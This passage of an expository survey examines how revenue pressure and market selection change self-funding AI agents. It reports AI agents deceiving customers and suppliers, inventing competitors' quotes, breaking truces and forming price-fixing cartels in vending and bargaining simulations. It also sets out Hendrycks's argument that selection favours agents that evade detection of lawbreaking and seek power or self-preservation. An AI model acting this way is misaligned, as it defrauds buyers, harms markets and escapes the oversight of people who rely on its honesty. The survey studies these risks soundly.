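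The sales gain has some support outside the simulation. In 925 comparisons, human participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the one from the Llama model trained on text feedback 520 times, or 56.2 percent. None of them spent money. Simulated customers are a weaker guide. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a sales benchmark on which models' scores with two customer simulators had a correlation of only 0.24. As a check, El and Zou repeated their experiments with a differently described audience. *Selling in the Wild* proposes measuring a sales agent's effect on revenue by randomizing real visitors to a website, and checking whether any gains come without more unsupported claims, complaints, returns or cancellations.

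Two other papers from 2026 address parts of the question without repeating El and Zou's experiment. *Learning to Sell* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 30 billion weights on seller surplus, the seller's gain from trade. The trained model extracted more surplus than general-purpose models with over a trillion weights, which tended to agree early and close many low-margin deals. It learned to find out what buyers would pay and match them to items. Training on money can therefore change how a model sells without necessarily making it lie. However, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in bargaining agents in experiments that included fine-tuning, and warns of the same risk in agents that companies train to maximize financial gain.

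A false claim in a sales pitch may be an honest mistake, and El and Zou's audit does not test whether the model knew the claim was false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a benchmark that accounts for what the model knows. It trains models on rewards for business success or for honesty and compares the effects on deception. Because it uses two random seeds per configuration and does not tune the training settings against the benchmark, it cautions that a null result would not prove that the behavior cannot be changed.

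Long business simulations show the effects of training less directly, because developers train commercial models on much more than revenue. The main problem in early simulations was incompetence rather than greed. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, could not restock the machine and tried to close the business after about 18 simulated days.

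Newer models are far more competent. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500, runs the business for a simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five solo runs in July 2026, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

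According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar coordination.

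Newer models have not always behaved worse than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post by the company that runs the tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels and earned less than its predecessors. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned in Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Because the models face much the same task, these differences probably come more from their training than from anything they learn while running the shop. The Opus 4.8 results are consistent with a trade-off between honesty and profit, but it is only one model and may have earned less for other reasons.

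### How long a learned rule lasts

Later experience can also undo good conduct that an agent has learned. In *Alignment by Socialization*, an unrefereed draft, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to calculate how quickly this could happen. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule that conflicts with it. For a self-funding agent, the task might be to close a sale and the rule might be to tell the buyer about a defect.

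The agent first meets this situation $n_H$ times among people who always reward it for following the rule. It then meets the same situation $n$ times in a setting that rewards only the completed task. The agent counts both kinds of lesson and breaks the rule with probability

$$f(n) = \frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}$$

The 1 and the 2 represent an agent that starts with no leaning, at a probability of one half. After the lessons in proper conduct, the probability is close to zero if $n_H$ is large. It returns to one half when $n = n_H$, so undoing the agent's disposition takes as many task-only lessons as it took lessons in conduct to form it.

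The first violation comes much sooner. Suppose that an evaluator checks one decision at each exposure. While $n$ is small compared with $n_H$, the chance of a violation at the $n$th check is about $n/n_H$. These chances add up to about $n^2/(2n_H)$ over the first $n$ checks, and the probability of seeing no violation is about $e^{-n^2/(2n_H)}$. This falls to one half at

$$n \approx \sqrt{2n_H \ln 2}$$

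A hundred times as many lessons in conduct therefore delay reversal a hundredfold but delay the first violation only about tenfold.

| Type of memory | Lessons in conduct | Task-only lessons until reversal | Task-only lessons until a violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every lesson | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts every lesson | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts every lesson | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Favors recent lessons | 10 | 5 | 3 |
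| Favors recent lessons | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

After 100 lessons in conduct, the agent's chance of breaking the rule at the twelfth check is only 12/113, or about 11 percent. An audit of its average behavior would show that it mostly complies, even though by then it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once. If many copies are checked at once, a first violation among them becomes more likely than not at an earlier check.

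The last two rows describe an agent with finite memory. After each lesson, it moves its probability of breaking the rule a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the lesson rewarded. If the fraction is 0.1 and the agent starts from perfect compliance, its probability after $n$ task-only lessons is $1 - 0.9^n$, which passes one half at the seventh lesson. No amount of earlier training can delay this. The agent keeps following the rule only if it regularly returns to a setting that rewards compliance. Finite memory helps when the right behavior changes over time, because the agent adapts sooner.

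The order of the lessons matters for an agent that goes straight to market. If its probability of breaking the rule starts at one half, one task-only lesson raises it to 0.67, and 100 such lessons raise it to 0.99. The agent would then need 100 lessons in conduct to return to one half.

These figures assume that every lesson is equally clear and that the agent keeps a separate count for each situation. The customer-service agent changed much faster than this model would predict. If it had kept such counts and its first 50 rounds had all taught it to refuse unreasonable refunds, one contrary lesson would have raised its probability of granting one to only about 4 percent. An agent that retrieves its most successful cases may give a single striking incident far more weight than a count would. Brennan and colleagues also found, in experiments with small neural networks, that the retention of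 experience and the training target both affected what the networks learned, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way. They also compare learned rules with built-in prohibitions, which no later lesson can weaken, and conclude that the choice depends on how much harm a violation would do and how confidently the designer can specify the right conduct in advance.

### Changed goal or changed conduct

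An agent can put revenue first out of habit, without having money as its goal. The difference would show in unfamiliar situations. If customers stopped buying contract reviews, an agent with a habit of preferring that paid work might keep offering it, whereas an agent with money as its goal would look for something else to sell. Arike and colleagues call it intrinsification when an AI system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent objective. They looked for early signs of it in their agents' behavior but made no claims about internal states.

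The agents' reports of their own goals may not show that those goals changed. Asked at the end of a run what goal it was following, GPT-4o mini named one that conflicted with its original goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These runs combined a profit phase with later pressure to keep seeking profit. A model's answer draws on the same context as its trades, so a long record of profit-seeking could produce both without any lasting objective behind them. The random strings suggest habit, since an agent that copies meaningless text from its own history is not pursuing a goal by doing so.

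In the Bidding Arena, the agents did deceive deliberately. Ying and colleagues examined the reflections the agents wrote after revision without guidance and found that Gemini had explicitly chosen deception in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent. But the researchers had given the agents the goal of winning the contract, so the agents had found a new way to pursue a goal they already had. The shop simulations also give agents their goal, which is profit, so there is no other mission for profit to displace. Another recent one, *AutoVend* (2026), tells the agent every day to "maximize your net assets".

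El and Zou's results are also easier to explain as a change in conduct. Their training rewarded the model for writing pitches like those that had sold well. Afterwards, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more. It may simply have picked up a more exaggerated style.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent that has a mission other than profit, but must pay its own bills, goes back to the mission once it can afford to. Arike and colleagues came closest, but their agents sought profit because they were instructed to, and did not need the profit to keep running.

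Brennan and colleagues suggest a test that could help distinguish two kinds of agent. An evaluator varies the value of completing the task while keeping the agent's history and the importance of the rule fixed. In their model, an agent that weighs the task's value against the rule's importance breaks the rule more often as the task becomes more valuable, while an agent that has only learned how often each choice earns a reward breaks it at the same rate whatever the task's value, as long as it treats the situations alike.

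Suppose the legal-help agent turns away one tenant in ten when a business offers $5 for the slot, and five in ten when the offer is $50. The agent is then giving weight to the money, but it might still seek the money for the tenants' sake, either to stay open or to serve more of them later. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to run the test when the agent's bills are covered well into the future and extra income cannot pay for more free cases.

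## How market selection changes a population of agents

Market selection can act on a population of agents only if the agents differ in some trait (variation), their copies resemble them in that trait (heredity), and agents with more of it tend to last longer or leave more copies (unequal propagation). *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin.

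AI agents can easily meet all three conditions for selection. Agents vary because owners give them different missions, models and tools, and even two agents on the same model can behave very differently if their instructions differ. Heredity is simple for software because a copied prompt is identical to the original. An agent that is never copied still carries its traits forward by staying in business. Propagation is unequal wherever some agents go bankrupt while others earn enough to pay for copies. It can also be unequal among agents that don't pay their own bills, because owners shut down the ones that do badly and reuse the prompts of the ones that do well.

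Selection requires that agents differ, that children inherit those differences, and that the differences affect survival. If all legal-help agents are identical, there is nothing to select among. If they differ but each parent writes its child's instructions from scratch, a profitable agent's child will be no more revenue-seeking than any other agent's child, so the parent's habits won't spread. If a donor pays every agent's bills, the number of free cases an agent takes no longer affects whether it survives.

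If agents are copied perfectly, selection stops changing the population once every agent descends from the most profitable one. It can resume only when someone edits an agent, a copy differs from its original or a new agent arrives.

### Profit without a profit motive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, applied similar reasoning to firms. Economists usually assumed that firms maximize profit, but Alchian objected that this gives a firm no guidance when the future is uncertain. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss, and nobody can say in advance which will earn more. Economists could still predict which firms would survive, because loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do.

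He illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an observer might take their drivers for careful planners. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed course. In the same way, the legal-help agents came to serve few tenants although no agent changed. If a foundation then began paying for free cases, the agents that take many tenants would do better, provided some of them were still running or somebody had kept their files.

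A second example shows why interviews can miss market selection. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that use less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm still ends up using less labor. Auditing agents one at a time has the same weakness, because closures can change the population's average conduct even if no agent changes its own.

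Firms can survive without maximizing profit. Alchian argued that survival requires "realized positive profits", which need not be the largest possible. According to Econlib, an economics website, economists have often interpreted his argument through Milton Friedman's view that a theory's assumptions need only be good enough to give accurate predictions. In the legal-help example, bankruptcy alone would remove only the agents that take more than 30 free cases a week, because an agent that takes 30 breaks even and one that takes 20 makes a $50 profit.

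Competition can make it harder for an agent to stay profitable. If copies of the most profitable agents crowd the market and the price of a contract review falls from $5 to $4.50, the agent with 30 free cases loses $35 a week and the agent with 20 makes only $10. For Alchian, an agent's position relative to its actual competitors is what matters. He also thought that firms spread profitable habits by imitating successful rivals, and that they sometimes innovate by accident when they imitate badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. An owner who copies a prompt from somebody else's profitable agent is also imitating a successful rival, so selection can work even if agents can't copy themselves.

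A business can also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A business's long survival is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many others started. Similarly, if each of 1,000 AI agents has a 50% chance of going bankrupt each month, about one will last ten months.

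### How long a takeover takes

Suppose a population contains a revenue-seeking lineage with $A$ agents and a mission-first lineage with $B$ agents. In each generation, the first grows by a factor of $e^{a}$ and the second by a factor of $e^{b}$. The growth advantage of the revenue-seeking lineage is $s = a - b$. If $q$ is its share of the population, its odds are $q/(1-q)$, which equals $A/B$. After one generation,

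$$\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \frac{A\,e^{a}}{B\,e^{b}} = e^{s}\,\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

The odds multiply by $e^{s}$ every generation, so their natural logarithm, called the logit of $q$, rises by $s$. The number of generations needed to go from a share of $q_0$ to a share of $q_1$ is therefore

$$T = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(q_1) - \operatorname{logit}(q_0)}{s}$$

A limit on the total number of agents does not change the ratio between the two lineages if it shrinks both in the same proportion.

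In the worked example for the Price equation, high-revenue agents left 1.2 descendants each and low-revenue agents left 0.8. This multiplied the high-revenue agents' odds by 1.5 and raised their share of the population from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. Here $s = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If their advantage stayed the same, they would reach 90 percent between five and six generations after the start.

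| Growth advantage, $s$ | Extra growth per generation | Generations from 1% to 50% | Generations from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 460 | 919 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 92 | 184 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 46 | 92 |
| 0.41 | 50% | 11 | 23 |
| 0.69 | 100% | 7 | 13 |

A takeover is easy to miss at first. With an advantage of 0.10, a lineage that starts at 1 percent of the population reaches 7 percent after 20 generations, 10 percent at generation 24, and 90 percent at generation 68. A lineage that starts as a single agent in a million is 10,000 times rarer, but it would take only three times as long to reach half the population, at 138 generations. The formula leaves out the risk that such a lineage dies out by chance while it has few members.

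Growth advantage uses logarithms because growth compounds. A lineage of trading agents might grow by 60 percent in good generations and shrink by 40 percent in bad ones, with equal numbers of each. Its growth averages 10 percent per generation, but one good and one bad generation leave it at $1.6 \times 0.6 = 0.96$ of its original size. A lineage that never grows or shrinks would slowly displace it. High average earnings therefore don't guarantee a takeover if the whole lineage depends on the same volatile market.

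The advantage $s$ can also change as the lineage spreads. If revenue-seeking agents compete for the same customers, each new copy makes the others less profitable. The formula must then sum a separate $s$ for each generation, and the takeover may stop partway if $s$ falls to zero. Predicting the takeover time in days, or telling whether selection is faster than learning, also requires the length of a generation.

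### A market whose agents cannot learn

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which agents could be selected but could not learn. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same unchanging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its separate reasoning mode switched off. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. They had no memory, received no feedback, and were not told about payments, rivals or bankruptcy.

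Every prompt descended from a plain instruction to work for an arithmetic-answering service and submit a numeric answer. The researchers had the model write 20 variations of this instruction, one for each of the first 20 agents. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one set of runs, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid one unit for every token they wrote but nothing for mistakes.

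An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt for a new agent, and gave the new agent 1,000 units. The model had no information about which market the prompt came from or why the original agent had done well.

Rewriting might change prompts in a consistent direction even without selection, so the researchers also ran a control with no money. In each round of the control, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table shows the averages for ten runs of each kind.

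| | Correct answers, round 1 → 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 → 25 | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Final share of largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Fining errors made the population's answers accurate, while charging for tokens made them short and usually wrong. No agent could remember an earlier round, so these trends had to come from changes in which prompts the population contained. Late prompts in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", and those in the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

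The control's rise from 38 to 67 percent complicates the first result. The rise was statistically significant before correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.039) but not after (p = 0.117), and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful. If it does, rewriting could account for some of the 57-point gain in the market with fines. It probably accounts for no more than half, because the control replaced two agents a round and the market with fines replaced fewer than one, so the control's prompts were rewritten more. The final gap between the two, 94 against 67 percent, was significant (p = 0.041).

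The fall in accuracy under token charges is much firmer evidence of selection, because accuracy moved in the opposite direction in the control. Runs with token charges ended at 10 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent in the control (p = 0.005). Token use was also lower than in the control, so the researchers attribute both declines to selection. They could not attribute the rise in token use under fines for errors to selection, because 443 tokens was not significantly more than the control's 383.

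An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had no such control. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, agents played a donation game for ten generations, and the top half survived each time. New agents devised their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those using GPT-4o. The result could reflect selection or the way each model revises advice.

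### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens had a price

Correlated traits change together because they share a cause, which in this experiment was writing out intermediate steps. Language models struggle to multiply five-digit numbers in one step, and a model that writes out the steps uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was almost as high in the control, at 0.78, so selection did not create it.

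The Price equation shows how a price on one trait can move the other. Let $z_1$ be an agent's token use and $z_2$ its accuracy. If fitness depends only on token use and falls in a straight line as token use rises, so that $w = c - b\,z_1$, then the selection term for accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z_2) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2)$$

The covariance on the right is positive because wordier agents are more accurate. The whole expression is therefore negative, so selection lowers accuracy even though no one charges for accuracy.

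A charity could cause the same problem by accident. Suppose it runs many legal-help agents, closes those with the largest computing bills and copies the rest. Agents that read the whole lease before answering cost more than agents that skim it. If tenants can't tell good advice from bad, the careful agents will disappear and the charity will see only that its costs have fallen. This is less likely where somebody checks the work. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse in such fields, but point out that in other fields nobody can check the answers or nobody bothers to.

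Every agent in the market with token charges received the same 100 units per answer, so the market rewarded agents for spending less. An agent needed to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. The average in the last round was still 160, so the average agent was losing 60 units a round, and selection had favored agents that lost money more slowly. This fits what little is known about real self-funding agents, most of which spend more than they earn.

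In the experiment, selection alone made a service fail at its purpose. The ancestral prompt described an arithmetic-answering service, and 25 rounds later nine answers in ten were wrong. This shows that the agents' conduct on arithmetic problems changed, but not that they adopted revenue as a goal, since they did not know that money existed. Whether selection in richer settings would favor selfish aims as well as profitable conduct is in dispute.

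### The loss of founding lineages

In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from the same one of the original 20 agents. A population like this has lost most of its initial variety, and its members share whatever else was in the winning founder's prompt, useful or not. If the market then began to fine agents for errors, selection could not favor careful prompts until rewriting produced them again.

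Founding lineages also disappear without selection. In the control, an average of 13 of the 20 were gone by the end, and the largest survivor held 32 percent of the population. Anyone who applies the takeover formula to a winner after the fact will mistake some of this luck for an advantage. Growing from one agent in 20 to 32 percent over 24 rounds of replacement gives an apparent growth advantage of about 0.09 a round, although no lineage in the control had a real one. The same rough calculation gives 0.23 for the runs with token charges, where the largest lineage reached 93 percent. An investigator who finds that one lineage of trading agents has taken over a small platform would need to compare it with a control without selection before crediting its strategy.

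The design resembles a standard evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly copies, alters and filters candidate solutions. Its agents did not trade, talk or set prices. The researchers used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. They present their setup as one set of conditions sufficient for selection. The result provides little evidence about how often real markets meet those conditions.

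### Selection for good work

Selection by wealth can improve performance if wealth depends on good work. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to do this. As in the arithmetic market, all the agents share one frozen model but have different prompts, and those that run out of money disappear. But these agents work together on a task, and the payment for it depends on the result.

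Each agent has a fixed bid and a condition that determines when it can act. At every step, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the finished task. Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier act in turn, with bids of 2, 5 and 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, so it gains 3. The executor receives 8 from the verifier, so it also gains 3. The verifier collects the 10 and gains 2.

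If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 8 while the other two agents still make their profit, even if one of them caused the error. But a verifier that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and the executor then has no buyer and starts to lose money too. Repeated failures therefore spread losses back along the chain to the agent responsible.

Between tasks, agents periodically pay rent, and any with negative wealth leave. Some new agents are variations on the richest one, and others are failed agents whose prompts have been amended to fix what went wrong. The arithmetic market had no such correction, because its rewriting was blind. In the Price equation, correction belongs to the transmission term, so not all of the system's improvement comes from selection.

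The bids closely match Alchian's argument: no agent ever changes its bid, yet the surviving bids approach what a turn is worth. Agents that bid more than they can recover go bankrupt, while those that bid too little make a profit and are copied. Each newcomer bids slightly more than the highest competing bid. Qi and colleagues prove that this process brings the highest surviving bid close to the true value, assuming that the same situation keeps recurring, its payoffs stay stable, and nearly ideal newcomers always have some chance of appearing.

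In a test on competition mathematics, agents using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, each limited to part of the work and to short outputs, went from 15.9 percent correct to 57.0 percent in their best run. Their average across runs was 43.9 percent, below the published score of 51.9 percent for a single agent with the same model and no such limits. On questions about company finances, the limited agents averaged 52.5 percent, above the single agent's 45.0 percent.

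In the financial test, the average fell from 52.5 to 33.5 percent without variations on the richest agents, to 26.0 percent without corrected versions of failed agents, and only to 48.0 percent without the auction. These results are consistent with Alchian's point that what becomes common depends on what somebody tries as well as on what survives.

The token-charging market paid the same for any answer, whereas Qi and colleagues scored the agents' work and paid for success, so an agent could not grow rich for long on wrong answers. Even this better design is vulnerable to collusion, as its creators acknowledge. Colluding agents can pay one another without limit because payments within the group cancel out. Bankruptcy removes them only if the group as a whole loses money to outsiders, so a cartel that breaks even can persist and may even become a monopoly.

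### Spore.fun

Spore.fun ran selection outside the laboratory, with money from the public. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a company that rents out secure computing, launched it on 25 December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months through social media posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its developers, who also supplied some of the data.

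Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. It raised money by creating its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people trade mainly for its popularity, and promoting it on the social network X. Proceeds from the coin paid for the agent's computing. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If it failed to do so within a set period, such as 14 days, the rules required it to destroy itself and leave any remaining money to a common treasury.

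The crypto writer 0xjs describes how money passed between generations of agents. An agent kept 10 percent of its own coins. When it reached the threshold, it sold some of them to raise 10 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to launch a child. The child then gave its parent 5 percent of the new coin, so the parent could profit if that coin did well.

A child inherited its parent's settings with random changes. These settings included how often to post, how to word its prompts and how much money to keep available for trading. All the agents used the same language model. The first two children, Adam and Eve, began with identical code but had different conversations on X, which their memories recorded. Adam later announced that he wanted no features for human interaction in his descendants, while Eve welcomed suggestions from the community. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different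 contents of the two memories and see no sign of conscious choice. Tong, a developer, then chose to make this learned difference hereditary by drawing up different rules for the two family lines.

Human traders had more influence on the outcome than anything the agents inherited. The agents sold no service whose quality a buyer could judge. They needed attention, and Hu and Rong found that 16,268 of the original agent's 17,214 posts were replies to other accounts. The agents also launched during a boom in coins linked to AI chatbots. Six days before Spore.fun opened, Fortune (2024) reported on the boom and noted that one of these coins had peaked at $1.3 billion in November and since fallen to $510 million. A developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that large sums flowed into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they existed. Buyers had seen very little of the agents' behavior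 by then.

Traders known as "snipers", some of them bots, nearly ended the experiment. They watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up a child's coins as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. According to Hu and Rong, this wiped out the first generation, which evidently did not include the original agent. The developers then spread the next launch over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least. When legitimate buyers complained, the developers had an agent test a series of launches and publish the address only of one whose early buyers looked genuine. Without these changes there might have been few later generations, although Phala's promotional account states that the agents "evolve without human intervention".

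Spore.fun therefore met the conditions for selection in principle, but it is poor evidence about which conduct selection favors. Births rose from two to six, then fell to four and then one. An agent born during the boom had better prospects than one born in the slump, regardless of the settings it inherited. Spore.fun also had only one run, with 13 births, and no comparison population in which survival was random. Hu and Rong did not measure how strongly each agent put earnings ahead of other aims, and no agent had a separate mission that earnings could displace.

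By 18 May 2025, all 13 of those descendants had stopped running. Only the original agent remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Because the population had also consisted of just that agent at launch, the Price equation would attribute none of the change in the population's behavior over that period to selection. Any change in the surviving agent came from its own memory or from its developers.

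## Whether selection favours revenue as a goal or only profitable conduct

Whether an agent goes bankrupt or gets copied depends on what it earns and spends, whatever its reasons for earning. Suppose two legal-help agents sell the same number of contract reviews at the same price. One sells them to keep helping tenants, while the other would sell them even if no tenant ever called. In a week when no tenants call, both do the same work and end with the same balance, so market selection favours neither. In terms of the Price equation, unless agents with a goal behave differently from those without it, the goal can covary with fitness only by chance.

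The two agents behave differently when the mission costs money. If a tenant and a paying client want the same slot, the first agent takes the tenant and gives up $5. Selection then works against that agent, and how strongly depends on how much it gives up and how fast its rivals can grow.

### What a mission costs in growth

Suppose two lineages earn the same weekly return $r$ on their money and use whatever they keep to pay for more copies. One keeps its whole surplus. The other spends a share $m$ of its surplus on its mission and keeps the rest. Each week the first grows by a factor of $1+r$ and the second by a factor of $1+(1-m)r$, so the first has a growth advantage of

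$$s = \ln\frac{1+r}{1+(1-m)r}$$

If the return is 10 percent and a fifth of the surplus goes to the mission, the two factors are 1.10 and 1.08, and $s$ is about 0.018. The lineage that keeps everything then takes $\ln 99/s$, or about 250 weeks, to grow from 1 percent of the population to half, by the takeover formula. If the return is 100 percent, the factors are 2 and 1.8, and the same takeover takes about 44 weeks.

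| Weekly return | Weeks to reach half if the rival spends 5% of its surplus | If it spends 20% | If it spends 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,280 | 2,318 | 926 |
| 10% | 1,009 | 250 | 99 |
| 100% | 181 | 44 | 16 |

Even a return of 1 percent a week compounds to about 68 percent a year, which is more than most businesses earn. At that rate, a lineage could give away a fifth of its surplus for more than 44 years before being overtaken by a rival that started at 1 percent of its size and reinvested everything.

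A mission funded from surplus does not slow the growth of a lineage that only breaks even, because that lineage has no surplus to give. The unchanging legal-help agents had a harder commitment to meet, since they had to take 50 free cases a week whether or not they could afford them. A fixed quota like theirs can bankrupt an agent in a bad week, when a commitment to give a share of surplus would shrink.

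Growth at the higher rates could not last. At 10 percent a week, $1,000 would become about $22 trillion in 250 weeks, and the agents would run out of customers long before then. If closures remove agents from both lineages at the same rate while the survivors still earn 10 percent, the takeover takes the same time. If crowding instead pushes the return down to 1 percent, the rest of the takeover takes about nine times as long. The figures of 250 and 44 weeks therefore apply to a market where closures keep making room for new agents and returns stay high.

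Even if one lineage took over the whole market, its success would not reveal its goal. A lineage that keeps its whole surplus would grow at the same rate whether it values money for its own sake, its creator never gave it another mission, a software fault blocks its payments to charity, or it plans to make those payments later.

### Missions that pay and missions that can wait

A mission can also bring in revenue. Suppose customers prefer to buy contract reviews from an agent that helps tenants. A lineage that spends a fifth of its surplus on tenants can keep pace with a rival earning 10 percent a week if it earns 12.5 percent. If it earns 15 percent, it keeps 12 percent after that spending, so it outgrows the rival and could go from 1 percent of the population to half in about 255 weeks.

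Customers have rewarded good conduct in other industries. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that airlines compete on their safety records, and that the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But customers' preferences select for what customers can see. Everyone hears about a plane crash, whereas someone who buys a contract review cannot easily find out how many tenants the agent has served. A lineage that advertises the mission but spends nothing on it would therefore earn the same 15 percent, keep all of it, and outgrow the honest lineage.

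When a mission is profitable, an agent that cares only about money will pursue it. Its conduct will match that of an agent devoted to the mission until customers lose interest.

An agent can also postpone its mission spending. Suppose it starts with $1,000 and earns 10 percent a week. If it gives away a fifth of its surplus every week, after a year it has spent about $13,400 on its mission and has $54,700 left. If it gives nothing until the year ends, it has $142,000, so it can spend $87,300 on its mission, six and a half times as much, and still have $54,700 left. Until it spends that money, it grows exactly as fast as an agent with no mission.

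The arithmetic leaves out the tenants who lost their homes during the year and the competition among patient lineages. A lineage that waits two years will outgrow one that waits one, so selection will favor ever later dates. The mission also has to survive the wait. In the simulated investment funds that Arike and colleagues studied, the longer an agent had pursued profit as a means, the worse it was at returning to its real goal.

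Copying errors can also erase the instruction to spend. Suppose one agent in a hundred loses it in each generation, perhaps through careless rewriting. During the wait, agents without the instruction do as well as the others, so selection does not remove them. After 69 generations, only about half the lineage would still have the instruction. In the Price equation, this loss belongs to the transmission term because it comes from copying rather than selection.

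### Why competition might favor selfish agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) predicts that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, with no motivation to cooperate with humans. He argues that competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If he is right, it won't be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because less altruistic AIs from other developers will outcompete them.

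Hendrycks illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. Companies give their agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and add side-constraints such as "don't break the law." A less responsible company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law." Its agent can do everything a stricter agent can and a few things more. It may rarely use the extra freedom, but it does better whenever breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. Other companies copy the successful design, and people stop checking its work after months without a visible mistake. He adds that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than calendar time, and that several generations of AIs might fit into a few minutes.

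A founding mission resembles a side-constraint, because it rules out some profitable choices. But extra options help an agent only if it judges them well. If each violation gains $100 and one in 50 leads to a $10,000 fine, 50 violations lose $5,000 on average. An agent that never breaks the law will outlast one that breaks it because it underestimates the risk. In markets where cheats are caught and punished often enough, selection can favour agents that never break the law.

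The story is also mostly about conduct. The agent that avoids getting caught still has the goal its company gave it, planning a marketing campaign. Hendrycks also expects successful agents to seek power and preserve themselves, but as a means to their goals, since an agent has to keep running to achieve them. An agent devoted to helping tenants would have the same reason to protect its balance.

The idea that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal is known as instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require selection. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. Money is clearly useful to a self-funding agent, but an agent can fail to act on that fact, as the vending-machine model did when it tried to close its business.

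### Machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) present a model without goals. Firms run machines on electricity, and software divides each machine's output between hardware, meaning new machines with the same software, and consumption goods, meaning whatever people want to buy. The software is represented by a single number, $h$. If a machine uses $e$ units of electricity and produces $f(e)$ units of output, the first $h$ units become hardware and the remaining $f(e)-h$ become consumption goods.

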